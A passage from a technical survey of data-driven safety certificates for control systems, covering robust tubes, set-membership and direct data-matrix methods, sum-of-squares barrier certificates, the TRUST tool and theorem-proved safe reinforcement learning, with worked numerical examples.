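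A deviation from the plan that stays within the tube can lower the score by only a limited amount. The guaranteed score is therefore the plan's score minus the largest change that any such deviation can make to any single condition. If no controller can guarantee a positive score, the method looks for the controller with the smallest worst-case violation.

### The gene-switch case

Sadraddini and Belta test the method on a simulated genetic toggle switch, in which two genes repress each other. The state is the two repressor concentrations, each between 0 and 1, and the two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. The controller must steer the state into one region within 10 steps, then keep it visiting both that region and a second one, with waits of at most 10 steps for each. The state must always avoid a third region.

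From 400 evenly distributed samples, the fitting program found two cuts and four linear functions that came within 0.07 of every recording. Widening produced boxes with half-widths between 0.13 and 0.33. The nominal plan had a score of 0.13, but the tube subtracted 0.33, so the guaranteed score was 0.13 − 0.33 = −0.2. This score limits how far the closed loop can violate the formula but does not certify that the loop satisfies it. The state might, for example, enter the forbidden region to a depth of 0.2, a fifth of the concentration range.

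In 1,000 simulations of 60 steps each, every score was above −0.2. Sadraddini and Belta take the gap between the bound and the simulated scores as a sign of how conservative their method is. Some gap is expected with any worst-case bound, because the simulations drew disturbances at random, and random disturbances seldom all push in the worst direction.

Two of the published figures do not meet the method's conditions. The simulated noise reaches 0.05 in either direction, so two outcomes of the same state and input can differ by 0.1, yet κ₀ is 0.05. Correcting κ₀ would add 0.05 to the half-width of every box and lower the guarantee to −0.25 at best. The theorem also requires the tube around each planned state to fit inside one region, but a tube 0.56 wide and 0.66 high does not fit inside any of the four regions. The example therefore illustrates the calculation but does not prove a bound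 of −0.2 for this system.

### Why worst-case models are conservative

Most of the width of the boxes comes from the gaps between samples. The 400 samples cover two states and two inputs, so if they form a grid, it has about 4.5 values per variable. A point midway between grid points is then about 0.11 from the nearest sample in each state variable and 0.22 in each input. With the constants used, κₓ = 1.5 and κᵤ = 1, the nearest sample alone leaves an uncertainty of about 0.05 + 0.17 + 0.22 = 0.44 in either direction. Other samples reduce this, but halving the grid spacing would take 6,400 samples. Samari and colleagues consider methods that need such grids suitable mainly for simulators, where an engineer can start the system in any state.

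Several simplifications make the tube wider. Each region has one box, which must be large enough for the region's worst point. The tube must hold for every order of switching between the four linear functions, although the actual order depends on the state. Sadraddini and Belta also design the plan and the feedback separately, which makes the computation easier but may miss a better combination.

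Less conservative versions quickly become too slow to compute. The fitting program has one yes-or-no variable for each sample and cut, 800 in the gene-switch case, and took about five minutes to solve. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. A tube made of several boxes can be tighter than a single box, but a three-box tube for a different system with two state variables and two modes took 95 seconds. By the paper's formula, that program has 288 yes-or-no variables, and the same tube with ten state variables would need almost 19 million. All of this work is done before the controller runs, and the running controller only has to solve a small convex problem at each step.

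The guarantee also depends on the continuity constants. Sadraddini and Belta warn that estimating them from the same recordings is unsound, but admit that an engineer may have no other option, and suggest multiplying the estimate by a safety factor. The factor makes an error less likely but does not rule it out, and it also makes the boxes larger. If the constants are much too small, the widening program may have no solution, which reveals the mistake. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* illustrates the opposite failure.

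This 2025 paper uses a known Lipschitz constant to find an invariant set, which can be empty when the constant is large or the data are sparse.

### One trajectory and a limited horizon

Some systems never provide 400 well-spread samples. For example, an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing has only a few seconds of data from after the failure. *Controller Synthesis for Safety of Physically-Viable Data-Driven Models* (Ahmadi, Israel and Topcu, 2018) uses a single trajectory. It fits a smooth curve through the recorded states and extends it into the future. The engineer supplies a limit on how far the system's true velocity can be from the slope of this curve. The result is a *differential inclusion*, a continuous-time model that gives a set of possible velocities instead of one.

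They then search for a barrier certificate that depends on both state and time. Because the possible velocities lie between two extremes, they only need to check the certificate at those extremes, just as checking the largest a was enough in the scalar example. Physical laws can shrink the set further. For example, a pendulum of fixed length must stay on a circle.

In one example, the method received 20 samples of a system with one state variable, x, and the system was unsafe when x was 9 or more. The method certified safety up to time 2.49, and the real system became unsafe at 2.66. In a second example, a simulated airliner lost 80 per cent of its lift, and 25 samples from the first two seconds were enough to certify a safe landing speed.

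These guarantees cover only a fixed period, and the method assumes measurements without noise. It also needs a velocity limit that still holds after the last recording, when the fitted curve is an extrapolation. The theorem for designing controllers adds little, because its conditions require the barrier function to fall even when the input is zero, so any system that meets them is already safe without the controller. The paper's simulation, in which a controller lands the aircraft safely after a surge in thrust, is therefore better evidence for that controller than the theorem.

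### Less conservative sets for linear systems

Recent work on linear systems has measured how much is lost by not knowing the model. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (Wang and Angeli, 2026) treats systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu with unknown matrices A and B. Each recording rules out the pairs (A, B) that would require more noise than the bound allows. The remaining pairs form a bounded set only if the recorded states and inputs vary in enough independent directions. In the scalar example, the first recording has u = 0, so it would have given no information about the input's effect if that had also been unknown.

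When the noise bound has flat faces, the consistent set does too, so the engineer can check a controller at the set's corners alone. If one quadratic function shows that the controller pulls the state inwards at every corner, it shows the same for every model in between. Checking only the corners adds no conservatism beyond the choice of a quadratic function. For ellipsoidal noise bounds, Wang and Angeli use a test that is easier to compute but can reject good controllers.

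Sensor noise is harder to handle than noise in the system. If the sensor reads x + v instead of x, the error in the equation for the next reading is v⁺ − Av, so its size depends on the unknown A. In one dimension, with a up to 1.5 and sensor errors up to 0.1, this error can reach 0.25. Wang and Angeli use the data to bound the effect of A, then use this bound to build the consistent set. The set is larger than necessary because they treat the errors of successive samples as unrelated, although each sensor error affects two samples.

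They test the method on a simulated flight vehicle with two state variables. With 1,000 samples and sensor noise of at most 0.01, the tube computed from data had an area about 1.0 per cent larger than the one computed from the true matrices when the tubes had straight sides, and 5.2 per cent larger when they were elliptical. The gap generally grew with fewer samples or more noise. The comparison used the same feedback rule with the data as with the true matrices, so it leaves out any loss from having to choose a rule that works for every model consistent with the data. The gap is much smaller than in the gene-switch case largely because every sample from a linear system provides information about the whole state space.

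Part of this advantage can carry over to nonlinear systems if the unknowns are a finite list of parameters. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) searches for the largest flat-sided set that contracts under every system compatible with the data, representing those systems by the corners of the set they form. For general nonlinear systems, the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes that the optimisation problems are non-convex even when the model is known, which makes them hard to solve reliably.

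### Fitting the model and the invariant set together

Sadraddini and Belta fit the model before they consider the controller, and name doing both at once as future work. Mulagaleti and Bemporad (2025), in *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness*, do this for a model that blends several linear systems. Small neural networks set the weights of the blend according to the state. The training minimises

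average squared prediction error + τ × r,

where r is small if the model has a large invariant set and infinite if the method finds none. The constant τ sets how much the second term counts. Among models that predict about equally well, the training therefore prefers one that is easy to control safely.

A simple proof of invariance has to cover every possible blend of the linear systems. Many of these blends never occur inside the invariant set, and covering them makes the set smaller than necessary. Mulagaleti and Bemporad calculate a lower limit on each weight within a box around the current set and exclude blends with any weight below its limit. They then recompute the set, which changes the box, and repeat.

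Their test system is a simulated oscillator with a strongly nonlinear spring. They measure conservatism with a cost that is lower the closer the model can get to the corners of the permitted output range without leaving its invariant set. Fitting the model first and computing the set afterwards gave a cost of 22.7. Their earlier joint method gave 5.1, and the new one gave even lower values. All the models predicted new data about equally well, with fit scores between 90.6 and 90.9 out of 100, so prediction accuracy alone would not have shown which model was best for safe control.

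The invariance proof covers the learned model with disturbances confined to a box. Mulagaleti and Bemporad set this box to the range of the prediction errors on 2,000 further samples, enlarged by 1 per cent. The guarantee holds for the real system only if every later error stays inside the box, which the samples cannot prove.

### Refining the model and the controller in turns

New recordings can reduce conservatism after the controller starts running, and a proof that covers the old set of consistent models also covers the new, smaller set. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) intersects the set of models from each new batch of data with the previous set and proves that the true model stays in the intersection, so the reachable sets computed from it are still guaranteed to contain the real behaviour.

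The controller can change along with the model. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, use *model predictive control*, which plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again. Each plan must end in a *terminal set*, where a simple feedback rule is known to stay safe from then on. After every step, Dey and Bhasin:

- discard the models that cannot explain the latest transition;
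- update their best estimate of the system;
- recompute the feedback rule, the terminal set and the tube.

Dey and Bhasin treat the difference between the estimate and the real system as part of the disturbance, so the tube narrows as the consistent set shrinks. Most earlier methods of this kind needed one feedback rule that stabilises every model in the initial set, and such a rule may not exist. Dey and Bhasin need only a rule that stabilises the current estimate. However, they assume that each model in the initial set has a terminal set that can withstand the disturbance calculated from the initial uncertainty, so this uncertainty must not be too large. If a change of model leaves the planner without a feasible plan, the controller switches to a robust backup. They prove that, with this backup, the constraints hold at all times.

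*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) also uses a shrinking set of models, but builds it from a statistical estimate, so the set contains the real system only with high probability. The safety guarantee is therefore probabilistic too.

The data can also come from deliberate experiments. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* describes a procedure that runs experiments only inside the current safe set and uses the new recordings to enlarge it. The guarantee lasts beyond the calculation's fixed horizon only if the system can always return to a region where it can remain safely. The researchers apply the procedure to a tiltrotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight.

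Refinement by intersection assumes that the system does not change. Suppose that in the scalar example a rises to 1.45 after the engineer has narrowed it to [1.15, 1.35]. A new recording from x = 1 with u = −0.5 and no noise gives x⁺ = 0.95, which allows any a from 1.35 to 1.55. The only value in both intervals is 1.35, so a appears to be known exactly, but the value is wrong. The controller u = −0.5x is still certified, but it can now let the state go from 1 to 1.05. An engineer who expects such changes can widen the old interval before each intersection by the most that a could have moved, which makes the consistent set larger again.

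## Certificates computed directly from recorded trajectories

Set-membership methods start from a description of the consistent set. For some classes of systems, an engineer can skip this description and compute a controller and its certificate directly from the recorded data. The simplest case is a linear system without noise, because any weighted sum of its recorded steps is also a step the system could take.

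### The data-matrix formula

Let the system be x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where the engineer knows neither A nor B. The recorded states form the columns of a matrix X0, the inputs applied there form the columns of U0, and the states that followed form the columns of X1, so X1 = A·X0 + B·U0. Take any matrix G with X0·G = I, the identity matrix, and let K = U0·G. Multiplying the equation by G gives

X1·G = A·X0·G + B·U0·G = A + BK.

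The right-hand side is the closed loop under the controller u = Kx, and the left-hand side contains only G and recorded data. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) therefore searches for G instead of A and B.

Suppose the engineer does not know that the system is x⁺ = 1.25x + u, but has two noise-free recordings of it, with x = (1, 0.5), u = (−0.5, 0) and x⁺ = (0.75, 0.625). The entries of G are weights on the two recordings.

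- G = (1, 0) uses only the first recording. The weighted state is 1, as required. The gain is K = −0.5 and the closed loop is 0.75, so the state shrinks by a quarter at each step.
- G = (2.5, −3) gives the weighted state 2.5 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 1. The gain is K = 2.5 × (−0.5) = −1.25 and the closed loop is 2.5 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.625 = 0, so the state reaches zero in one step.

Both results agree with the hidden equation, since 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 and 1.25 − 1.25 = 0. But from x = 1 the second controller needs an input of size 1.25. If the input is limited to 0.5, as in the earlier scalar example, the engineer has to add that limit as a separate constraint.

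With several state variables, the engineer also needs a function that falls along every trajectory. De Persis and Tesi look for a matrix Q that makes the block matrix

[ X0·Q, X1·Q ; (X1·Q)ᵀ, X0·Q ]

symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, which is a semidefinite program. The gain is then K = U0·Q·(X0·Q)⁻¹, and the function V(x) = xᵀ(X0·Q)⁻¹x falls at every step. The states where V is below a given level fill an ellipsoid, and each such ellipsoid is an invariant set. V is therefore a barrier certificate if one of the ellipsoids contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones. With sufficiently varied data, every stabilising gain K comes from some Q of this kind, so the method does not overlook any.

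De Persis and Tesi tested this on a simulated chemical reactor that has four state variables and two inputs and is unstable without control. Fifteen samples were enough to find a controller that stabilised it. From the same samples, they computed the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), the controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. This LQR differed by about 10⁻⁷ from the one computed with the true matrices.

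### How varied the data must be

If the engineer records the system only while the controller u = −0.5x is running, every recorded input is −0.5 times the state. Then U0·G = −0.5·X0·G = −0.5 for every permitted G, so the engineer can use the data to certify only that controller. For U0·G to take every possible gain, the rows of X0 and U0 must all be linearly independent, which requires at least n + m samples for n state variables and m inputs.

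An engineer can choose inputs that guarantee this by using a lemma that Willems and colleagues published in 2005. An input sequence is *persistently exciting* of order L if no fixed linear relation holds among L successive inputs throughout the recording. If the order is at least n + t and the system is controllable, every trajectory of t steps is a weighted sum of t-step pieces of the recording. For the one-step formula, t is 1 and the recording needs at least (m + 1)n + m samples, or 14 for the reactor. An engineer can therefore calculate in advance how long an unstable system must run without a stabilising controller. If that is too long, De Persis and Tesi suggest adding a varied signal to the input of any controller that already stabilises the system.

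Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, show how an engineer can stabilise a system with too little data to identify it. In their example, an unstable system with two state variables and one input passes through the states (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.25, 1) while the input is −1 both times. Identifying the system would take at least three steps, and infinitely many pairs (A, B) agree with these two. But X0 is square and invertible, so G must be its inverse. This gives K = (−1, −0.5) and the closed loop

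[ 0.5, −0.5 ; 1, 0.5 ],

which is stable. Every consistent system has this same closed loop under this controller, so the data determine how the controlled system behaves even though they leave the uncontrolled system open.

Van Waarde and colleagues prove that noise-free data are enough for stabilisation if and only if some matrix G with X0·G = I makes X1·G stable. Unlike stabilisation, LQR essentially requires data rich enough to identify the system. Stabilisation still requires a single controller that works for every system consistent with the data, and there may be none even if each system can be stabilised separately. For example, if the only recording is x = 0, u = 1, x⁺ = 1, both x⁺ = x + u and x⁺ = −x + u are possible. The first needs a gain between −2 and 0 and the second a gain between 0 and 2, so no single gain works for both.

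### What noise does to the formula

If noise W disturbs the recorded next states, X1·G differs from the true closed loop by W·G, so large weights in G amplify the noise. In the scalar example, suppose each recorded next state is wrong by up to 0.1. With G = (1, 0), the true closed loop lies between 0.65 and 0.85. With G = (2.5, −3), the error can reach 5.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the closed loop lies between −0.55 and 0.55, which is still stable. If the errors can reach 0.2, the ranges widen to 0.55 to 0.95 for the first controller and −1.1 to 1.1 for the second. The second controller, which appeared to bring the state to zero in one step, may then be unstable, although the slower first controller is still guaranteed to be stable.

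De Persis and Tesi prove that the controller found by a modified semidefinite program stabilises the system if the noise is small enough relative to the signal. Checking this condition requires a bound on the noise. In the reactor example, the proof covered noise of order 10⁻⁴, but in simulations the program reliably found stabilising controllers with noise about a hundred times larger, at 10⁻², and succeeded more than half the time at 10⁻¹.

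Much of the research still assumes cleaner data than most machines provide. *Direct Data Driven Control Using Noisy Measurements* (2025) says earlier work commonly assumes accurate measurements of the full state, and is one attempt to work from a single trajectory of noisy measurements instead.

### Sum-of-squares certificates for polynomial systems

A polynomial system is nonlinear in the state but linear in its unknown coefficients. The engineer lists the terms that may occur, such as x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and treats each as a recorded quantity. The weights can then depend on the state, and a formula like the one above gives the closed loop.

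Proving safety now means showing that certain polynomials are never negative, which is intractable in general. *Sum-of-squares programming* instead uses a stricter condition, which requires each polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)², so it cannot be negative. A semidefinite program can search for such a decomposition. If the search fails, the polynomial may still be non-negative.

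Luppi, Bisoffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven design of safe control for polynomial systems*, use this to find a controller and an invariant set together from noisy data. Their system runs in continuous time, and the recordings contain the state, the input and the rate of change of the state. The method has three steps:

1. The samples and the assumed disturbance bound determine the consistent set of coefficients.
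2. A semidefinite program encloses this set in the smallest ellipsoid it can find, because the later calculation needs that shape.
3. Sum-of-squares programs look for a polynomial h and a controller such that h decreases at a rate of at least ε wherever h = 0, for every choice of coefficients in the ellipsoid. The states with h ≤ 0 then form an invariant set.

The unknowns in the last step are multiplied together, so Luppi and colleagues alternate between two programs, each of which holds some unknowns fixed. They enlarge the invariant set as far as the safety limits allow and test the method on a simulated platoon of two cars.

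The noise bound applies to the experiment, but the basic guarantee is for a system without disturbances afterwards. If disturbances of size up to √ω continue, the set remains invariant as long as the slope of h on its boundary is at most ε/√ω. The engineer can add this bound on the slope as another sum-of-squares condition.

### The TRUST tool

*TRUST* (Gardner, Nejati and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source web application that automates these calculations for data without noise. It handles linear and polynomial systems in discrete or continuous time. The user uploads one trajectory of states and inputs and describes the state space, the initial states and the unsafe states as boxes. For a polynomial system, the user also lists the terms in the dynamics. TRUST checks that the data are varied enough, then returns either a barrier certificate with its levels and a controller, or an error message.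 It can instead search for a stabilising controller.

Gardner and colleagues tested TRUST on simulated systems, using a laptop. The table gives some of the times.

| System | State variables | Samples | Safety | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey, continuous time | 2 | 12 | 51 s | 50 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, continuous time | 2 | 15 | 346 s | 348 s |
| Lorenz system, discrete time | 3 | 12 | 949 s | 721 s |
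| DC motor, linear, continuous time | 2 | 15 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s |
| Linear test system, continuous time | 4 | 16 | 6 s | 0.1 s |
| Linear test system, continuous time | 6 | 16 | 91 s | 0.2 s |
| Linear test system, continuous time | 8 | 20 (16 for stability) | 1,009 s | 0.4 s |

Because the user supplies the list of terms, the method needs far fewer samples than the 125,000 that a Lipschitz bound required for the car. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. For the eight-variable linear system, finding a controller takes less than a second, and nearly all of the 17 minutes is spent on a sum-of-squares search for the two levels that separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. That step could be much faster because the certificate is quadratic. Its highest value on a box is at one of the 256 corners, and its lowest can be found by solving a small convex problem. This shortcut doesn't work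 for polynomial systems, and the largest polynomial example has three variables.

The DC motor is also an easy test, since it settles without a controller. For linear and discrete-time systems, the certificate has the same value at x and −x. It therefore cannot separate an initial state from an unsafe state directly opposite it, at the same distance from the origin or closer. None of the conditions limits the size of the input, so the engineer must check separately that the actuators can deliver the inputs the controller computes.

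The most demanding requirement is the list of terms. Gardner and colleagues advise a user who knows only the highest degree to include every term up to that degree. This gives nine terms for the Van der Pol oscillator, although its equations contain only three. Eight variables and degree 3 give 164 terms, and TRUST needs more samples than terms. If the user leaves out a term that matters, the closed-loop formula is wrong, and the check that the data are varied enough does not detect the omission.

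### Beyond polynomials

One way to handle other nonlinear systems is to stay close to an equilibrium, where the dynamics are linear apart from a small remainder. De Persis and Tesi treat this remainder as a disturbance during the experiment. The resulting controller stabilises the equilibrium but is safe only in some neighbourhood of it.

Gardner and colleagues cite a 2024 extension by Wooding and Lavaei to dynamics beyond polynomials, which uses *k-inductive* barrier certificates. As Samari and colleagues explain, such a certificate may rise by a bounded amount in up to k − 1 single steps, but after any k consecutive steps it must be no higher than it was before them. This helps with the closed loop from van Waarde and colleagues. Starting from (1, 0), the squared distance from the origin goes from 1 to 1.25, then 1.06, then 0.45. It is not an ordinary certificate because it rises in the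 first step, but it falls by at least 48 per cent over any three steps, so it works with k = 3. The unsafe states must be far enough away to leave room for the temporary rises.

Samari and colleagues also describe *closure certificates*, introduced in 2024, which assign values to pairs of states instead of single states. These certificates can prove conditions that depend on long sequences of steps, such as whether a system visits a region infinitely often. Neural networks can represent more general certificates than polynomials can, but a solver must then check the certificates.

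Other researchers have extended direct methods to *switched linear systems*, which switch between several linear rules. In *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control*, Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2026) certify the stability of such systems even when the noise has no upper limit, if the engineer can bound the probability of large errors. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence, not with certainty.

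### Whether to fit a model first

Supporters of direct methods hope to avoid fitting a model and perhaps also to achieve better control. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2021) described whether they succeed as largely unsettled. Supporters cite the result by van Waarde and colleagues that two recorded steps can be enough to stabilise a system but too few to identify it. They also argue that fitting a model first discards information that the controller might have used. Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky (2021), in *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations*, point out that choosing the best model and then the best controller for it is not the best overall strategy, apart from special cases. In their simulations, direct control did better on nonlinear systems, where the fitted linear model was wrong however much data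 it used.

The case for fitting a model is strongest when the data are noisy. Suppose the scalar example has a third recording with x = 1 and u = 0, where noise changes the recorded next state from 1.25 to 1.26. The weights G = (0, 252, −125) satisfy the formula's requirement, since 252 × 0.5 − 125 × 1 = 1. They give a gain of zero and an apparent closed loop of 252 × 0.625 − 125 × 1.26 = 0. This implies that the state goes to zero if the controller does nothing, when it actually grows by a quarter at each step.

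Zeng, Bako and Ozay (2024), in *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR*, prove that this happens in the standard direct program for LQR. With any Gaussian noise, however small, and at least (m + n)(n + 1) + n samples, the program returns a gain of zero with probability 1. For a system the size of the reactor, 34 samples are enough. A zero gain uses no input and appears to bring the state to zero at once, so no other controller can score better. Penalising large weights helps with short recordings, but Zeng and colleagues prove that the gain still tends to zero as the recording grows, since many small weights can then have the same effect. With a least-squares model, by contrast, more data average out the noise, and a small error in the model causes only a small error in the LQR controller.

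A further constraint on G removes the problem. The weights (0, 2, −1) combine the recordings into a step with zero state and zero input, so the next state should also be zero, and any nonzero value is noise. If the engineer requires G to be orthogonal to all such combinations, the only choice with zero gain is G = (0, 0.4, 0.8). The closed loop is then 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 1.26 = 1.258, which correctly shows that the system is unstable. A least-squares fit gives the same number. In general, direct design with the orthogonality constraint is equivalent to identifying the system and designing for the estimate. *Data-Driven Covariance Steering Control Design* (2023) applies this result to controlling the spread of a system's state.

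Dörfler and colleagues find a similar connection for predictive control, where the controller plans ahead by combining recorded trajectories. They show that the direct method with suitable penalties is a relaxed version of the two-step method, with the penalties implicitly performing the identification. Strong penalties suit linear systems with random noise, where the two-step method did better in their simulations, while weaker penalties suit systems that no model in the chosen family fits well.

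The difference is even smaller for proofs of safety. Luppi and colleagues call their method direct, but they compute a set of models when they enclose all the possible coefficients in an ellipsoid. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) likewise interprets design from data as robust control, the design of one controller for a whole set of systems. Both routes also assume a known family of equations and a bound on the noise. Fitting a model does provide one extra check, because large leftover errors suggest that the family or the noise bound is wrong. In the three-recording example, such a mismatch between the data and the assumptions made the direct program's controller look better.

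Vuille and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated network with five state variables that switches at random among three unknown linear rules. They measured how much data each approach needed to certify stability with 95 per cent confidence, and did not design a controller. With small Gaussian noise, the method that fitted a model needed about 800 samples and the direct method about 2,200. The model-based method was also much faster. Its guarantee does not require a perfect fit, because it uses half of the samples only to measure how often the model's predictions are wrong.

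They then turned about one sample in 250 into an outlier by making its noise a thousand times larger. The model-based method still certified stability, but the direct method no longer did. A direct certificate has to hold for every sample, including the outliers, whereas the model-fitting procedure discarded the samples that fitted worst. The model-based method had an advantage in this second comparison, because the direct method had no comparable way to discard samples. Vuille and colleagues suggest using robust scenario optimisation to add one.

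## Theorem-proved controllers for several candidate models

A theorem prover, unlike a sum-of-squares search, accepts any valid chain of reasoning, including steps that a person supplies. It can therefore handle software that switches between modes and equations that contain symbols instead of numbers. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses a theorem prover to keep a learning controller safe when the designer has several plausible models and does not know which is right.

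The method uses induction for the model and deduction for the controller. The differential equations in a model are an assumption about how the world behaves, so they can come from data. The control logic follows from those equations and the safety condition, so it can be proved correct.

### Hybrid programs and differential dynamic logic

A *hybrid program* describes a machine whose software makes decisions at separate moments while its physical state changes continuously. It consists of a few kinds of statement:

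| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | set x to any real number |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true |
| α ; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α∗ | run α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = e & Q} | let x change at rate e for any length of time while Q remains true |

*Differential dynamic logic* adds to ordinary logic the formula [α]P, which means that P is true in every state that the program α can reach. Fulton and Platzer's example is a car on a straight line, with position p, velocity v and acceleration a:

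v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0) ; {p′ = v, v′ = a})∗] v ≥ 0.

The formula means that if the car is not moving backwards and A is positive, the car will never move backwards, however often the controller sets the acceleration to A or zero and lets the car travel for any length of time. The star allows any number of control cycles, so the horizon is unlimited. One proof covers every positive value of A because the formula leaves A as a symbol.

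To prove such a formula, the user supplies an *invariant*, a formula that describes an invariant set of safe states. Here v ≥ 0 is enough, since neither action reduces the velocity. The user writes the proof as a short script, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it.

### Changing equations, controller and proof together

A *verification-preserving model update* takes a formula and its proof script and returns a changed formula with a script that proves it. Fulton and Platzer provide five general updates:

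- Replace a symbol, such as the maximum braking force, with a measured value in the model and the proof.
- Replace a worst-case bound with a closer approximation, and prove that the approximation is still a bound.
- Add a disturbance to the equations and widen the controller's safety margins to match.
- Turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and make the controller keep clear of the whole circle.
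- Learn linear dynamics from recordings.

The last update needs no starting model. Given recorded data and a safety condition, it searches exhaustively for differential equations that agree with the data, computes a controller from their solutions and writes the proof script. It handles only linear equations whose solutions can be analysed with a complete decision procedure. Fulton and Platzer note that Sadraddini and Belta cover more linear systems, but in discrete time and without a machine-checked proof. Unlike Sadraddini and Belta's widened model, equations that merely agree with the recordings may miss real behaviour, so it is best to treat them as one candidate among several.

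### Acting safely under every surviving candidate

The designer usually applies the updates before the machine runs, because rebuilding proofs takes time. This produces a finite set of candidate models, each with a controller and a proof. The ModelPlex tool derives two run-time checks from each candidate. The *controller monitor* accepts an action only if the proved controller allows it in the current state. The *model monitor* accepts an observed step only if it is consistent with the candidate's equations.

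Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, *μlearning*, wraps these monitors around any reinforcement-learning method. In each cycle it:

1. removes every candidate whose model monitor rejects the latest step;
2. lists the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept;
3. lets the learner choose from this list;
4. applies the action and gives the learner the resulting state and reward.

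Suppose a car has two candidate models. In the dry-road model, pedal position u gives a deceleration of 6u. The wet-road model is the same until the deceleration reaches 4 m/s², where the tyres start to slide. At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the car must keep to the wet-road limit of 23 metres while both models remain. If a pedal position of 0.9 then produces 5.4 m/s², the algorithm removes the wet-road model and the limit falls to the dry-road value of 17 metres.

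The safety theorem covers finite sets of candidates and actions. It guarantees that every state the system reaches is safe, provided that:

- one candidate is accurate, meaning that it has a proof, the system starts in its initial set and its equations explain every real response to the actions its controller allows;
- in every state reached, at least one action is safe under all the surviving candidates.

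No observation then rules out the accurate candidate, and every action passes that candidate's controller monitor. The real trajectory is therefore a run of a program that the proof covers. This holds whatever the learner chooses, so the guarantee applies both during and after training.

An engineer cannot confirm from the recordings that the set contains an accurate candidate. If the road is icy and full braking gives only 2 m/s², the car needs 41 metres to stop, and the first hard press of the pedal shows that both candidates are wrong only when it is too late to stop in time. The published algorithm then has no monitors left, so it treats every action as safe. An engineer would have to add a fallback for this case. The same problem arises if a dry road becomes wet after the algorithm has removed the wet-road model, because removal is permanent.

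Separate proofs also don't guarantee an action that is safe under every candidate, because two candidates may need opposite inputs. An engineer can sometimes avoid this conflict by experimenting early. Suppose the candidates are x⁺ = 1.25x + u and x⁺ = 1.25x − u, and x must stay between −1 and 1. At x = 1, no input is safe under both. But at x = 0.5, the input 0.1 is safe under both, and it leads to 0.725 under the first model and 0.525 under the second, so the result identifies the right model.

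### Choosing actions that rule models out

In the car example, gentle braking never distinguishes the two road models, so a learner that only brakes gently may have to keep to the 23-metre limit forever. An active version of μlearning sometimes forces an informative action, at a rate the designer sets. It uses each candidate's prediction of the next state to find an action that is safe under every candidate and would rule out a wrong one, such as braking hard once while the gap is still large.

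Fulton and Platzer prove that, with probability 1, only the accurate model eventually remains if every state offers, for each wrong candidate, an action that can distinguish it from the accurate model. This is a strong condition. For example, candidates that differ only in how well a car brakes can't be distinguished while the car is stationary.

Removing at least one model whenever possible does not always leave the smallest set. In one counterexample, the candidates are x′ = 0, x′ = 5 and x′ = x, and the controller can set x to 1 only at the start. Suppose x′ = 0 is correct. Setting x to 0 rules out x′ = 5, but x then stays at 0 under both remaining models, so the controller can no longer tell them apart. Setting x to 1 would have ruled out both wrong models. Failing to find the right model reduces performance, but the safety theorem still holds.

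### Cruise control and a pedestrian crossing

In the main simulation, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car, and an unknown factor p multiplies its commanded acceleration. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, with p chosen at random once per episode. Fulton and Platzer compared μlearning with their own 2018 method, which starts from a single model and offers no guarantee when that model is wrong. μlearning never violated the safety condition, had 204 fewer crashes and earned more reward.

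In another simulation, a car crosses an intersection that contains a second car, then meets a pedestrian who may stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. The algorithm restores the full set of candidate models when the second task begins. The guarantee holds across tasks only if every state in which one task can end is a safe starting state for the next.

The true model is among the candidates in these simulations, so they test the algorithm but not its main assumption. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand and used discretised models, which leaves a gap between the proofs and the code that ran. They point to an existing verified compiler that could close it.

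### One proof with unknown functions

A finite list of candidates does not suit an unknown that is a number or a curve. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the unknown in the model as a symbol and uses a single proof to show that the controller is safe for every value the unknown may have. The controller uses only bounds on the unknown, and measurements tighten these bounds while the machine runs.

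One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. A commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, the strongest braking command, −B, slows the train at a rate of at least θ_min·B − φ_max. While this rate is positive, the invariant requires that the train could still stop in time:

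x + v² / (2(θ_min·B − φ_max)) ≤ e.

Better bounds can only raise the guaranteed braking rate, so a state that satisfies the invariant still satisfies it after an update. Feng and colleagues require every shield to have this property, because otherwise a state could lose its safety proof when new knowledge is added.

The unknown can also be a function. On a track of unknown slope, gravity adds f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x. The engineer assumes that f never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre. In one experiment, B = 4 m/s², F = 3 m/s², k = 0.0025 per metre and the initial speed is 30 m/s. With F as the only bound, the guaranteed braking rate is 1 m/s² and the stopping distance is 450 metres.

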